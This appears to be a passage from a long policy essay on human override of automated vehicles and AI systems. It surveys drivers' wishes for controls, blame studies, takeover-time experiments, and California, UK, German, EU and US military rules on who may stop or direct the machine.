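The highest figures come from the University of Michigan. In *Motorists' Preferences for Different Levels of Vehicle Automation*, Schoettle and Sivak (2016) asked 618 licensed US drivers online whether they would prefer a completely self-driving vehicle to keep "a steering wheel plus gas and brake pedals (or some other controls)", so that someone could take over if they wished. In all, 94.5% said yes, and no age group fell below 93%. A year earlier, *Motorists' preferences for different levels of vehicle automation*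 put the same question to 505 drivers, and 96.2% said yes.

Many of the people who wanted controls did not want a completely self-driving car. Only 15.5% of the 2016 sample chose complete self-driving for their own vehicle. But only 5.5% of the sample said no to controls, so even if all of them had chosen complete self-driving, about two thirds of the people who chose it still wanted a way to take over.

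In their question, Schoettle and Sivak did not mention that the controls might cost money or that a passenger who grabbed the wheel might cause a crash. They also didn't ask separately about a stop button, so people who wanted only to make the car pull over gave the same answer as people who expected to drive it home.

Cox Automotive, which sells services to car dealers, got a lower figure with different wording. In its online survey of 1,250 consumers in May 2018, 84% wanted the option to drive themselves even in a self-driving vehicle (Auto Dealer Today, *Study*, 2018). The other 16% would have been comfortable without it, according to ITS Digest's *Increasing Awareness Causing Public to Rethink Autonomous Vehicles* (2018). Cox's latest survey is the newest comparable poll. Marketplace's *Americans are warming up to the idea of autonomous vehicles, survey finds* (2026) reports only that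 "most" people still want the option of taking the wheel, which doesn't show whether the majority has shrunk.

Every year since 2019, the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a US research charity, has asked a national sample of about 2,000 drivers which level of vehicle automation they would be most comfortable owning if cost were no barrier. *Trends in U.S. Drivers' Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) reports the results. Respondents first watched a video explaining the levels, and the researchers kept only licensed drivers who said they understood at least some of it. Levels 2 and 3 were the most popular, each chosen by between a fifth and just over a quarter of drivers, and only Level 2 gained significantly over the period. Trust in Levels 4 and 5 to prevent crashes fell.

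Drivers have therefore been moving towards the kind of supervised system involved in the 2016 Tesla crash. Choosing Level 2 shows that people like the idea of being in charge, but not whether they would watch the road. The AAA Foundation notes earlier research in which some drivers turned to other tasks while the system was on.

People may want control mainly in case the machine malfunctions. In 2025, 33% of drivers were very or extremely concerned about lack of control at Level 2, while 47% were that concerned about a malfunction, rising to 81% at Level 5. This explanation fits trains less well. They can break down too, yet comfort with full automation rose for subways and trains while it fell for robotaxis, buses and private cars. Passengers have never steered trains, so perhaps they don't feel they are losing control. Trains may also seem safer because they run on fixed tracks.

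### Trust, and people who have already given up the wheel

General trust in self-driving vehicles remained low in 2026. In Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car* (2026), 71% of 5,119 US adults surveyed in February said they would be "not too" or "not at all" comfortable riding in a driverless car. JD Power's (2026) index of confidence in self-driving vehicles, based on an April survey of 2,898 vehicle owners, stood at 39 out of 100, the same as the year before, according to Auto Dealer Today's *Trust of Autonomous Cars Not Automatic* (2026). Britons were the most wary in YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars*, with 73% uneasy about driverless cars.

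Robotaxi passengers give up control of the car, and they mostly like the result. Pew found that 40% of people who had ridden in a driverless car would be extremely or very comfortable riding in one, compared with 5% of those who hadn't. This gap overstates how much a ride changes someone's opinion, because people who are already comfortable with the idea are more likely to try it. Cox asked riders directly how their view had changed, and 83% said it had improved. That is better evidence, though it still comes only from people who were willing to ride.

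Polls differ on how many such people there are: Pew found 5% of adults, a Gallup poll in the Miami Herald found about 10%, and Cox found 18%, as reported in Scripps News' *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns*. Robotaxis have been spreading to new cities, which may explain some of the difference. Still, if three polls differ this much on a factual question, a ten-point gap between the answers to two pollsters' questions about wanting a steering wheel means little.

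Other road users cannot control a driverless car, and many want someone to be accountable for it. In a poll sponsored by a safety lobby, 81% of respondents were concerned about sharing the road with driverless cars, and 79% wanted safety standards for the remote staff who guide them (Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, *New Polling Data Shows Overwhelming Support for Safeguards for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). The sponsor was campaigning for such rules, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

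### Whom people blame

Elish drew her idea of the moral crumple zone from case studies. Awad, Levine and six colleagues (2020) tested a similar idea in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*. Across five studies, US participants read invented stories in which a car killed a pedestrian. Most of the cars had a primary driver and a secondary one who monitored and was supposed to step in after an error. Either could be a person or a machine. A human backed up by a machine resembles a car with an emergency system that takes over from the driver, and a machine backed up by a human resembles Tesla's Autopilot. Participants scored each driver from 0 to 100.

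In the wrongful-override story, the primary driver was on a safe course and the secondary driver swerved into the pedestrian. On a combined measure of blame and causal responsibility, participants scored the driver who swerved about 64 points higher than the other driver in the first study and about 58 points higher in the second. Whether the driver who swerved was human or machine made a difference of two or three points, too small for the researchers to treat as reliable.

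In the other story the primary driver was heading for the pedestrian and the secondary driver did nothing. Failing to override always meant that both drivers had erred, because there was nothing to correct unless the first had already gone wrong. Here participants did distinguish between people and machines:

| Study | Participants | Story | Extra points for the human when both erred |
|---|---|---|---|
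| 1 | 786, online task site | Plain description | 16.9 |
| 2 | 382, online task site | Plain description | 17.5 |
| 3 | 389, online task site | Choice between one death and five | 3.6 |
| 4 | 375, online task site | Styled as a news article | 10.7 |
| 5 | 2,000, national sample | Styled as a news article | 2.6 |

The machine's score also depended on whether a person was monitoring it. In the first study, a machine that drove badly scored 68 when another machine was monitoring it and 57 when a person was. In the second, a machine driving alone scored 76, and one with a human monitor scored 60. The machine made the same mistake each time, but it scored 11 to 16 points lower when a human monitor also failed, as one would expect from Elish's idea.

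The human–machine gap ran in the same direction in every study and in 33 of the 40 demographic groups in the national sample, but its size is much less certain. Studies 4 and 5 used the same news-style stories, yet the gap was 10.7 points among participants from a task site and only 2.6 in a representative sample, whose members scored both drivers in the high sixties. Awad and Levine warn that juries may let manufacturers off too lightly and that lawmakers should set safety standards instead. A gap of under three points is weak support for that. The participants also knew the crashes were invented and, unlike jurors, heard no arguments from lawyers.

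In the first study, a machine that wrongly swerved would score about 83, while one that failed to correct a human's fatal mistake scored 53. A manufacturer that cared more about avoiding blame than preventing harm would therefore make cars that can override their drivers wait longer to intervene than Inagaki and Sheridan's reasoning recommends.

Outside the laboratory, people seem willing to spread responsibility. In FOX 7 Austin's *Poll*, a majority of respondents in Austin, Dallas and Houston said manufacturers should bear some responsibility for crashes involving driver assistance. Agreeing to "some" responsibility is a low bar, and a campaign group ran the poll.

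### How little control is enough

People want a say over the output of other machines, not just cars. Psychologists use the term algorithm aversion for when people abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if it makes fewer than they do. The aversion is far from universal. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) note in *Algorithm appreciation* that people readily take algorithmic advice on routes, films and partners.

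Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, offered participants a bonus for accurately predicting how real high-school students had ranked on a maths test, using nine facts about each student. Participants could rely on their own forecasts or on a statistical model, which the researchers told them was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Among 288 people in a laboratory, 32% chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, 76% when they could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and 73% when they could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts entirely.

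A second study, with 816 people online, tested smaller limits on how far people could adjust the model's forecasts. When they could not adjust them at all, 47% chose the model. The share rose to 71% with a limit of 10 or 5 percentiles, and to 68% with a limit of 2. Two percentiles is small compared with an average error of 17.5, and people with that limit made adjustments of only about 1.3. The researchers concluded that people wanted some control over the outcome but cared little how much.

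The adjustments themselves did not improve accuracy. In a third study, researchers first assigned 818 people at random to a method. Those who could change the model's forecasts freely did significantly worse than those who had to use them unchanged, and those limited to changes of 10 percentiles did about the same as the model-only group. Participants then chose a method for a second round. The average error was 17.9 percentiles for those who made limited adjustments, 18.2 for those who used the model alone (a difference well within chance), 20.3 for those who adjusted freely and 24.5 for those who relied on themselves. Limited control helped by keeping people from using their own forecasts. It also seems to have built confidence in the model, since 30% of those who had been allowed to adjust later chose to use it unchanged, against 12% of those who had not.

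Predicting students' test scores favored the algorithm because participants had no information that the model lacked. Dietvorst and colleagues accept that large adjustments may improve accuracy when a person does have such information. The remote assistant in the empty-bag example has it, but a passenger who merely feels nervous usually doesn't.

### Wishes against the break-even rule

The break-even rule weighs the errors a person catches against the harm from needless overrides, so a steering wheel is hardest to justify in a completely self-driving car that works well. Yet 94.5% of Schoettle and Sivak's drivers wanted one in a completely self-driving car. Cox's 2026 survey shows a similar tension. Among people who had never ridden in a robotaxi, 64% would want it to be "significantly safer" than a human driver, while most respondents wanted the option of taking the wheel. A car that safe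 would leave an ordinary driver few errors to catch but just as many chances to override it needlessly.

In a US poll described in hi-tech.ua's *Robotaxis still not mainstream*, 32% of respondents would choose a taxi with a human driver even if the robotaxi were cheaper and guaranteed to be safe. Under the rule, a guaranteed-safe car has an error rate of zero, so no human could improve on it. These respondents may not have believed the guarantee. They may also like having a driver or care about the driver's job, neither of which the rule includes.

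Dietvorst's results suggest that giving people the control they want could improve safety, because some buyers would keep driving an ordinary car if they were refused a steering wheel. The rule ignores these buyers. In the earlier example, the better machine causes 10 harmful outcomes per million decisions alone and 52 with a person overriding it. Suppose that a human driving unaided causes 200. If 30% of people would accept the car without a wheel and 70% with one, the average is 143 without the wheel and about 96 with it. The wheel then reduces harm overall, even though it makes every automated trip more dangerous. But if 90% would accept the car without a wheel, the average is 29 without it and at least 52 with it, so the wheel increases harm overall.

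The outcome then depends on how many people would really refuse, and a stated preference is weak evidence of that because respondents give up nothing by saying yes to a steering wheel. A two-percentile limit on changes to a forecast caps the harm a participant can do, whereas a steering wheel has no such limit. A closer equivalent in a car would be a button that asks it to pull over at the next safe place, or a choice of how much distance it keeps from the car in front. Schoettle and Sivak's question could not show whether people would accept either of these.

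## Laws on who may or must intervene

Most survey respondents want to be able to take over a self-driving car, but in a robotaxi the law mostly gives that power to people other than the passenger. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the state's permits for automated vehicles, adopted new rules on 28 April 2026. Among them, California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines a passenger as an occupant with no role in operating the vehicle. A passenger may summon the car and enter a destination, but doesn't switch the system on, monitor it or drive. People who work for the company do those jobs, and a separate state law gives emergency officials a way to have the car moved.

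### Test drivers

Of the people covered by California's rules, the test driver has the most direct power over the car. She must watch both the road and the system and be able to take physical control at any moment. She must also obey traffic law while the software is driving, except where safety requires otherwise, which seems to make her responsible if she lets the car run a red light.

The company must name each test driver to the DMV, which issues a permit for that person. The driver must have held a valid licence for three years, with no more than one violation point (the state's tally of traffic offences) and no at-fault crash that injured anyone. A conviction for drink- or drug-driving in the past ten years disqualifies her. Her training must include driving with an experienced driver who explains what the system can and cannot do, and practice in recovering from hazardous situations.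 The company must also match her experience to the maturity of the software, so a novice should not supervise an early prototype.

The training rule partly meets the tracing condition of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, which calls for someone who understands both the system and her own responsibility for it. The licence conditions do less, because they screen out people who drive ordinary cars badly, and supervising a system that rarely makes mistakes is a different skill. The conditions include no test of whether someone can react within a second after three uneventful hours, and the legal limits on working hours cover only test drivers of heavy trucks. The company itself certifies that its drivers are competent. A prosecutor could use these rules to prove that a test driver had a duty to watch the road, but they are not evidence that she was able to keep watching it.

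### Remote drivers and remote assistants

California distinguishes remote drivers from remote assistants, using definitions the DMV took from SAE International. Someone who steers or brakes for even part of the task counts as a remote driver. A remote assistant may give advice, set a revised goal for the car, or alert it that it should stop safely.

In California, remote drivers need an individual permit and the same clean record as test drivers. Remote assistants need only a valid licence and training for each type of request they handle. The state's DMV had planned to require permits for assistants too, but its *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that it dropped the plan after commenters pointed out that assistants don't perform the driving task. The DMV added that these workers often change jobs, so individual permits would burden the industry.

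Neither reason is very strong. An assistant who wrongly tells a car that the object in its lane is an empty bag can cause a crash without driving the car. High turnover is, if anything, a reason to check assistants more carefully. The department does require companies to train and assess assistants, certify them for each type of request and keep records. A company must also explain how it decides how many assistants to have on duty, but the rule sets no minimum.

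Both assistants and remote drivers must be able to immobilise the car, which means bringing it to a controlled stop in its current path and keeping it there. That may well be in a traffic lane. Elsewhere in the same rules, the DMV uses "vehicle immobilization" for a driverless car that is stuck in an active lane until someone drives it away, and companies must report every case. The one intervention that all remote staff must be able to make can therefore leave a car in much the same position that the DMV counts as a failure. It is still a sensible minimum, because stopping the car requires no judgement about where it should go next.

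California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* applies the same requirements to commercial services as to tests. Working hours are a gap here too. California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing for a legislative hearing, compares remote drivers with taxi drivers, who may not drive for more than 12 hours in 24 without a six-hour break. Remote drivers of heavy trucks have a similar limit, but those of robotaxis have none, and their employers need only describe how they will assess and reduce fatigue.

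The DMV also confirmed to the Assembly committee that a foreign driving licence counts as valid, so remote staff can work from outside the United States. Someone could therefore advise a car on a San Francisco street without ever having driven in the country. This may matter little for judging whether a bag is empty, but rather more for interpreting a Californian lane marking. From 1 July 2028, Senate Bill 1246, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026, will require companies to use remote drivers who are based in the United States and hold US licences, according to Engadget's *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*. Because the rule covers remote drivers, it appears to still allow assistants to work from abroad, although robotaxis usually get help from assistants.

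### Emergency officials

Until California's Assembly Bill 1777 became operative on 1 July 2026, the fire officer who wants a driverless car moved away from a hydrant had no legal route to the company beyond whatever contact details it had published. The bill, passed in 2024, gives her several legal routes. FindLaw reproduces the text.

Emergency responders, including police officers, ambulance crews and dispatchers, can call a free emergency line or speak through a two-way device in the car. The company must answer the line within 30 seconds, and the device must connect them within the same time. The person who answers must know the car's situation and be able to immobilise it, let the responder move it, or make it move as the responder directs.

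An official can also close an area to a company's cars. If her message identifies the place by address, junction or coordinates and states how long the emergency should last, the company must tell its whole fleet within two minutes to leave or avoid the area. There is no deadline for the cars to be gone. Before sending such messages, an agency must notify the company that it wants to do so, and the company then has 30 business days to supply the details. A town that has never given this notice may have no working channel in an emergency.

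An officer can move a car herself only if it has an override system, and companies don't have to fit one. If a car does have one, police and firefighters must have access to it and the company must train them. The DMV's draft rules appeared to oblige remote staff to let an official move any car, and makers of purpose-built vehicles, some of which have no steering wheel, doubted that they could comply. The department then limited the duty to cars that already have an override system. With any other car, the officer depends on the remote staff who answer her call, and they may not solve the problem quickly even if they pick up quickly. During the San Francisco blackout of December 2025, before the 30-second rule applied, Waymo kept one dispatcher on hold for 53 minutes.

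The statute leaves some doubt about whether remote staff must obey an officer when they disagree. It requires them to have "the ability" to carry out the officer's instructions. Only the DMV's rules expressly require them to obey, and only during traffic stops and vehicle inspections, when they must also keep the car still until an officer tells them otherwise. If an officer ordered a car at a hydrant to reverse towards a crowd, the company could argue that its remote assistant was entitled to check the cameras first. That might be the right outcome, but the text doesn't settle it, and a court would probably have to ask what the legislature was trying to achieve.

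Penalties are weak for now. Police can cite a company for a moving violation when nobody is in the car (Rodriguez, 2026, *Driverless cars can now get citations*). The citation, called a "notice of noncompliance", carries no set penalty, according to the Assembly briefing. Officers don't have to send the DMV a copy, so the department relies on the company to report the citation within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer saw a clear danger. From July 2028, Senate Bill 1246 will allow local penalties when a car blocks emergency crews for more than 30 minutes. It will also require companies to provide staff who can come to the scene, whom The Legal 500 calls "local incident technicians".

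The DMV has gained more usable powers. Before 2026 it could only suspend or revoke a permit, which it rarely did. When cars run by Cruise, a General Motors company, blocked emergency crews in August 2023, the department had to persuade Cruise to halve its fleet voluntarily. Now it can order a company to shrink its fleet, operate for fewer hours or in a smaller area, or bring back test drivers. These orders are a kind of override, but they apply to every car at once and are much too slow to help when one car is blocking a hydrant.

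### The person in the driver's seat

A privately owned car that drives itself on some roads raises a different problem, because its occupant alternates between driver and passenger. Britain has written the most detailed rules for this person, whom the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* calls the user-in-charge. The user-in-charge is in the vehicle and in a position to control it, but is not controlling it while a government-authorised feature drives. These provisions did not take effect when the Act became law, and the government planned to implement the full scheme in the second half of 2027.

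Under *Part 2 Criminal liability for vehicle use* (2024), the user-in-charge commits no offence through the way the vehicle drives, for example if it speeds or jumps a light. The law still treats her as the driver for everything else, so she must not be drunk or unlicensed, or switch on the self-driving feature when the vehicle is obviously in a dangerous state. SHMA's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on* explains that the authorised self-driving entity, a company that the government records on a public register, is responsible for the driving itself.

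A transition demand is the car's request that she take control within a set period. Her immunity ends when that period does, whether or not she has taken the wheel. A partial exception applies if the offence results from the vehicle's breach of certain authorisation requirements. The Act also covers bad handovers. If the car drifts into a bus lane and she takes over there, she is not guilty of being in the lane unless she stays in it when a careful driver would have left.

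In court, she must prove that she was the user-in-charge and that the transition period had not ended, which will probably require the car's own records. If she instead argues that the vehicle breached its requirements after the deadline, she needs only enough evidence to raise the point, and prosecutors must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.

Someone who climbs into the back seat while the feature is on legally remains the driver until another person takes over or the feature switches off. On a plain reading, she also loses the immunity, because she is no longer in a position to control the car. The drafters seem to have anticipated that some people would sleep while using an authorised motorway feature.

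Unlike the 2016 Tesla driver, who had a duty to supervise throughout his trip, a British user-in-charge does not have to supervise the car. This is because a car can be authorised only if it can drive itself safely and legally in the places and conditions the authorisation covers. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* calls this standard the self-driving test. The user-in-charge only has to respond to a request to take control, which is much fairer to her, provided the request arrives in time and she notices it.

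If nobody in the vehicle can take control, a licensed operator must oversee the journey. Using a driverless vehicle without this oversight carries up to two years in prison, or life if the vehicle kills someone. A person who could not reasonably have known that the oversight was missing has a defence.

The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, a UN treaty, requires every moving vehicle to have a driver who can control it at all times. An amendment in force since 2016 accepts systems that influence the driving if they meet UN technical rules, or if the driver can override them or switch them off. Under this amendment, a system that meets the technical rules need not let the driver override it. A further amendment, in force since 2022, lets a country treat an automated driving system as satisfying the requirement for a driver if the system complies with that country's own law.

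UN Regulation 157 sets the technical rules for automated lane keeping on motorways. A firm turn of the wheel overrides the system's steering, and braking harder than the system does overrides its speed control. The turn must be firm so that an accidental nudge from a knee has no effect. However, the system may reduce or suppress the driver's input if it detects that the input is about to cause a collision. UN regulators have therefore accepted, in this narrow case, Inagaki and Sheridan's argument that a machine may sometimes refuse a person's command. If the driver ignores a demand to take back control, the system must begin a manoeuvre to minimise risk, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the demand.

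Regulation 157 covers a single type of feature. UN negotiators later drafted a global regulation for automated driving systems in general and scheduled its adoption for June 2026. It combines tests, audits, monitoring after sale and a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough. Like the older technical rules, it covers what manufacturers must build and leaves blame and compensation to national law.

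### Germany's technical supervisor

Germany has allowed vehicles to operate without a driver in approved areas since 2021, provided a "technical supervisor" oversees them. The supervisor must be a human being but doesn't have to watch each vehicle continuously. Under the Road Traffic Act, the supervisor can deactivate a vehicle at any time and approve manoeuvres it proposes.

Suppose a driverless shuttle comes up behind a broken-down van and can pass only by crossing a solid line. It must not cross the line on its own initiative. It stops in a minimal risk condition, proposes a way round and sends the supervisor the data she needs to judge it. If the data are good enough and the manoeuvre endangers nobody, she approves it, and the shuttle drives itself past the van. Even if she approves it, the shuttle must check the manoeuvre itself, and must refuse and stay in a safe state if it would put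 people at risk.

This procedure suits the double-parked van much better than the hydrant, because it starts with a proposal from the vehicle. It also does little about Koopman's problem of a vehicle that never calls for help. The supervisor could deactivate such a vehicle if she knew about it, but her main duties begin when a vehicle signals her.

The German supervisor must also contact passengers once the vehicle has entered a minimal risk condition. Germany requires a technical qualification, typically in engineering, while California requires only a driving licence and company training. The difference suggests that German lawmakers saw the job as managing a machine and Californian regulators saw it as closer to driving. Neither set of rules rests on published evidence about who does the job better. In Germany, the vehicle's keeper, usually the company that runs it, is liable for injuries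 without proof of fault, and the keeper's insurance must also cover the supervisor.

Occupants of a German driverless vehicle can also deactivate it. This is similar to the pull-over button, which had no separate question in the surveys.

### Algorithms and weapons

Outside road traffic, laws on override are more general. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as programs that sort job applicants or assess claims for public benefits. Providers must design each system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and halt the system with a stop button or something similar. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. An organisation that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority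 to do it.

The Act sets an extra rule for systems that identify people remotely from a face or other bodily feature. Nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, with exceptions for some police and border work.

Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU's "digital omnibus", a package of amendments the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves the date to 2 December 2027 for most stand-alone uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 14 mostly does not cover cars because separate EU law governs vehicle approval.

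Article 14 should help people like Herbert, the executive in Kozlovski's hiring example, because the duty to make the output interpretable might have given him a reason to overrule the program. But the article sets no rate at which overseers must catch errors, so Green's doubts about oversight policies still apply. Even if a provider supplies a clear manual and a stop button, the overseer could still approve everything.

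The AI Act does not apply to systems built solely for military use. In the United States, the main policy on such systems is the Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023 to replace the 2012 version. It requires weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each attack. The judgment may come earlier, when a commander decides where, when and against what to use the weapon. Wood defends roughly this position.

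The directive treats override as a safeguard for some weapons. It defines an "operator-supervised" weapon as one that lets a person intervene and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. Certain supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed ships against fast or massed attacks are exempt from the senior review that other autonomous weapons need before development and again before fielding. A weapon must also stay within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop the engagement or request further instructions.

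The exemption makes the most military sense for missile defence, where an override is also hardest to use. A massed missile attack comes close to the kind of combat that Sparrow thought too fast for human approval. An operator may have a working switch but only seconds to decide whether a target on her screen is a missile or an airliner. The directive requires clear displays and trained operators, but how many wrong engagements those would prevent depends on the weapon and the crew.

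### Powers, duties and liability compared

| Person | May stop the machine | May direct it | Must respond | Who answers for harm or violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test driver (California) | Yes | Yes, by driving | At once, at any time | Company must show it can pay $5 million; driver must obey traffic law |
| Remote driver (California) | Yes | Yes, by driving | When the company assigns a task; to police at traffic stops | Mainly the company |
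| Remote assistant (California) | Yes | Goals and advice only | To requests assigned to them; to police at traffic stops | Mainly the company |
| Emergency official (California) | Through remote staff, or an override system if fitted | Can ask for a car to move; can close an area to a fleet | No duty to the car | Company |
| User-in-charge (UK) | Yes, by taking control | Yes, by driving | To a transition demand | Authorised company; the user once the transition period ends |
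| Technical supervisor (Germany) | Yes | Can approve a manoeuvre the vehicle proposes | To the vehicle's signals | Keeper, without proof of fault |
| Overseer of a high-risk system (EU) | Yes | Can disregard or reverse its output | As the organisation assigns | Provider and organisation face fines |
| Weapon operator (US) | If the weapon allows it | Within the commander's orders | As orders and training require | Commanders and operators, under the law of war |

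Lawmakers grant the power to stop a machine much more freely than the power to direct it, probably because people can agree that a machine should stop without agreeing on what it should do instead. That agreement has limits, as when a stopped car blocks an ambulance. The power to direct a machine usually comes with conditions, such as holding a licence or public office, or choosing only what the vehicle has already proposed.

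Liability mostly stays with the company or the keeper, regardless of who presses the button. This is consistent with Elish's concern about moral crumple zones. Britain's user-in-charge is the exception, because she can become responsible when the transition period ends, even if she has done nothing. The length of that period therefore matters a great deal, and the Act leaves it to the requirements for each authorised feature. Under the UN's lane-keeping rule, the car must normally wait at least ten seconds before it begins to stop on its own. At 130 km/h it covers about 360 metres in that time, and the law cannot guarantee that someone who has been reading a novel will understand the road ahead by then.

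## Experiments and road recordings of people taking over

The UN's ten-second rule and California's requirement that a test driver be able to take over at any moment both depend on assumptions about human attention. Researchers questioned those assumptions long before cars could steer themselves. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote mainly about process plants, where computers had taken on much of the routine control. She argued that designers automated whatever they could and left operators with the rest, which usually meant watching the computer and taking over when it failed, and that the better the computer worked, the less ready operators were to take over.

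### How a reliable machine weakens its supervisor

An experienced operator can move a process to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and makes the output swing around the target. Manual skills fade without use, so an operator who has spent a year watching a computer may perform like a beginner again. She will also struggle to tell whether the swings come from a fault in the plant or from her own clumsiness. She takes over only when something is probably already wrong, and the job then needs more skill than usual.

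The operator also lacks an up-to-date picture of the plant. Operators who ran a process by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. Bainbridge pointed out that anyone who has to take over suddenly must act on very little information until she has had time to check and think. Similarly, a driver who looks up from a novel may not know that a motorcycle has been riding beside her for the past kilometre.

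Citing experiments by the psychologist Norman Mackworth, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. She concluded that an alarm has to do the watching, which leaves the question of who notices when the alarm is broken. Koopman worries about the same problem with driverless cars that never call for help.

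Requiring proof of attention doesn't necessarily help. Plants often made operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without taking them in. Some cars similarly check for slight pressure on the steering wheel. One Tesla driver interviewed for *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* described forgetting to nudge the wheel while listening to music or talking on the phone, until the car beeped and switched the system off. But a driver who remembers to nudge the wheel may still be distracted.

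Bainbridge called supervising a computer "an impossible task" when the computer makes the decisions because human judgement isn't good enough. A person can't check, in real time, decisions that she could not have made herself. This applies more to a chemical plant than to a road, since a driver who is looking needs no special knowledge to see that her car is heading for a broken-down trailer. But if Bainbridge is right about attention, people catch a smaller share of a machine's errors as the machine improves, whereas the break-even rule held that share constant.

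Her remedies included a short period of manual control in every shift, practice on simulators, and machines that fail obviously, because an automatic controller that compensates for a fault can hide it until nobody can recover. She saw no role for a human in failures that develop within seconds. If engineers couldn't build a reliable automatic response to them, and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant. She also thought that the most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, might need the most spending on training.

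Bainbridge's paper was mostly an argument, supported by studies of plant operators and pilots. Driving experiments support her argument about attention. In the 2026 simulator study *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, drivers using hands-off assistance began to respond to hazards significantly later than when they drove by hand, and came closer in time to a collision. Most of them had anticipated the hazards when driving by hand. A simulator study like this can't show whether driving skill fades over years of assisted commuting, the slower process she described.

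### How long a takeover takes

Researchers usually measure takeover time from when the car asks the driver to take control, or a hazard appears, until the driver first brakes, steers or presses a button. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) covers 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The mean of the 520 average times from those studies was 2.72 seconds. A car at 100 km/h travels about 76 metres in that time.

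Average takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, partly because the experimenters set very different tasks. In the slowest case, drivers had a 60-second countdown. In another, they braked for a conspicuous red stop sign in 0.87 seconds. People who have more time use more of it, to check their mirrors or adjust their seat, so a long takeover time doesn't mean the driver couldn't have taken over faster.

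To separate the influences on takeover time, Zhang and colleagues fitted a statistical model. Its reference case is a driver who does not have to supervise the car and is busy with a visual task, but has nothing in her hands. She hears an alert in an urgent situation, with no other traffic to consider. The model gives these estimates when one condition changes at a time:

| Condition | Average takeover time (seconds) |
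|---|---|
| Reference case | 2.15 |
| Driver is supposed to supervise (Level 2) | 1.62 |
| Alert also vibrates | 1.80 |
| No visual task | 1.95 |
| Other traffic to consider | 2.58 |
| Alert makes no sound | 2.66 |
| Phone or other device in hand | 2.71 |
| Moderately urgent situation | 2.75 |
| Situation not urgent | 3.43 |

Holding a device delays a driver's takeover more than looking at a screen does. One likely reason is that moving the arms back to the wheel takes longer than perceiving and understanding the alert. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommended banning handheld activities wherever a takeover might be urgent, and thought that such rules, along with training, would help more than new alerts. They found no consistent effect of age.

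Practice had a large effect, with drivers responding about a second faster the second time they had to take over in an experiment. In 92 of the 129 studies the same people took part in several conditions, so an ordinary driver's first takeover would probably be slower than the published averages. The averages also leave out drivers who never reacted. Only five of the studies used a real car.

Zhang and colleagues warned against deriving safe time limits from their figures, but other researchers have come close to doing so. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* reports tests of two real cars in situations that made them drift out of their lanes. The cars warned the driver an average of 0.56 and 0.47 seconds before leaving the lane. The paper compares these times with 2.72 seconds, an average that it treats as the minimum a driver needs to regain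 control safely. Even so, both warnings came too late, because they gave drivers less time than the quickest average in any of the 129 studies.

An average also gives little information about the slowest drivers, who matter most for safety. *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) studied non-emergency handovers, such as when a car is about to leave the motorway. In a simulator, 26 people aged 20 to 52 drove at 70 mph, with and without a distracting task (Eureka Magazine, *Takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*). They needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take control (University of Southampton, *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety*, 2017). At 100 km/h, a car would travel about 714 metres in 25.7 seconds. Distracted drivers were slower, and their times varied more.

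The slowest response, 25.7 seconds, may overstate or understate how long drivers need. Waiting carried no risk, so that driver may have been finishing something first. But The Engineer's *UK team flags importance of transition time for driverless cars* reports that requests came every 30 to 45 seconds, so these drivers had good reason to expect one. Someone an hour into an uneventful trip could be slower. For a remote driver, the delay of the radio link would add to the response time.

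Stanton told The Engineer that designers need to accommodate the full range of response times, not just the average. If one driver in a thousand needed more than ten seconds, and a popular motorway feature made 100,000 takeover requests a day, 100 people a day would be unprepared when the UN's ten seconds ran out, even if the average driver needed only three. This is why the UN rule also requires the car to slow down and stop by itself.

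Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and concluded that results improve when drivers get more time to take over than they need, but get worse again when the extra time is excessive. A driver may mistake a very early request to take over for a false alarm and ignore it. The researchers propose a framework, which still needs testing, in which the car predicts how long its particular driver will need and adds a buffer. That seems sensible, although a car that badly overestimates its driver's readiness would be worse than one with a generous fixed limit.

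They also note that takeover times from real cars can differ substantially from simulator times. In one set of 1,143 takeovers from four vehicle manufacturers, the manufacturers' averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds, and Liang and colleagues calculated an overall average of 1.14 seconds.

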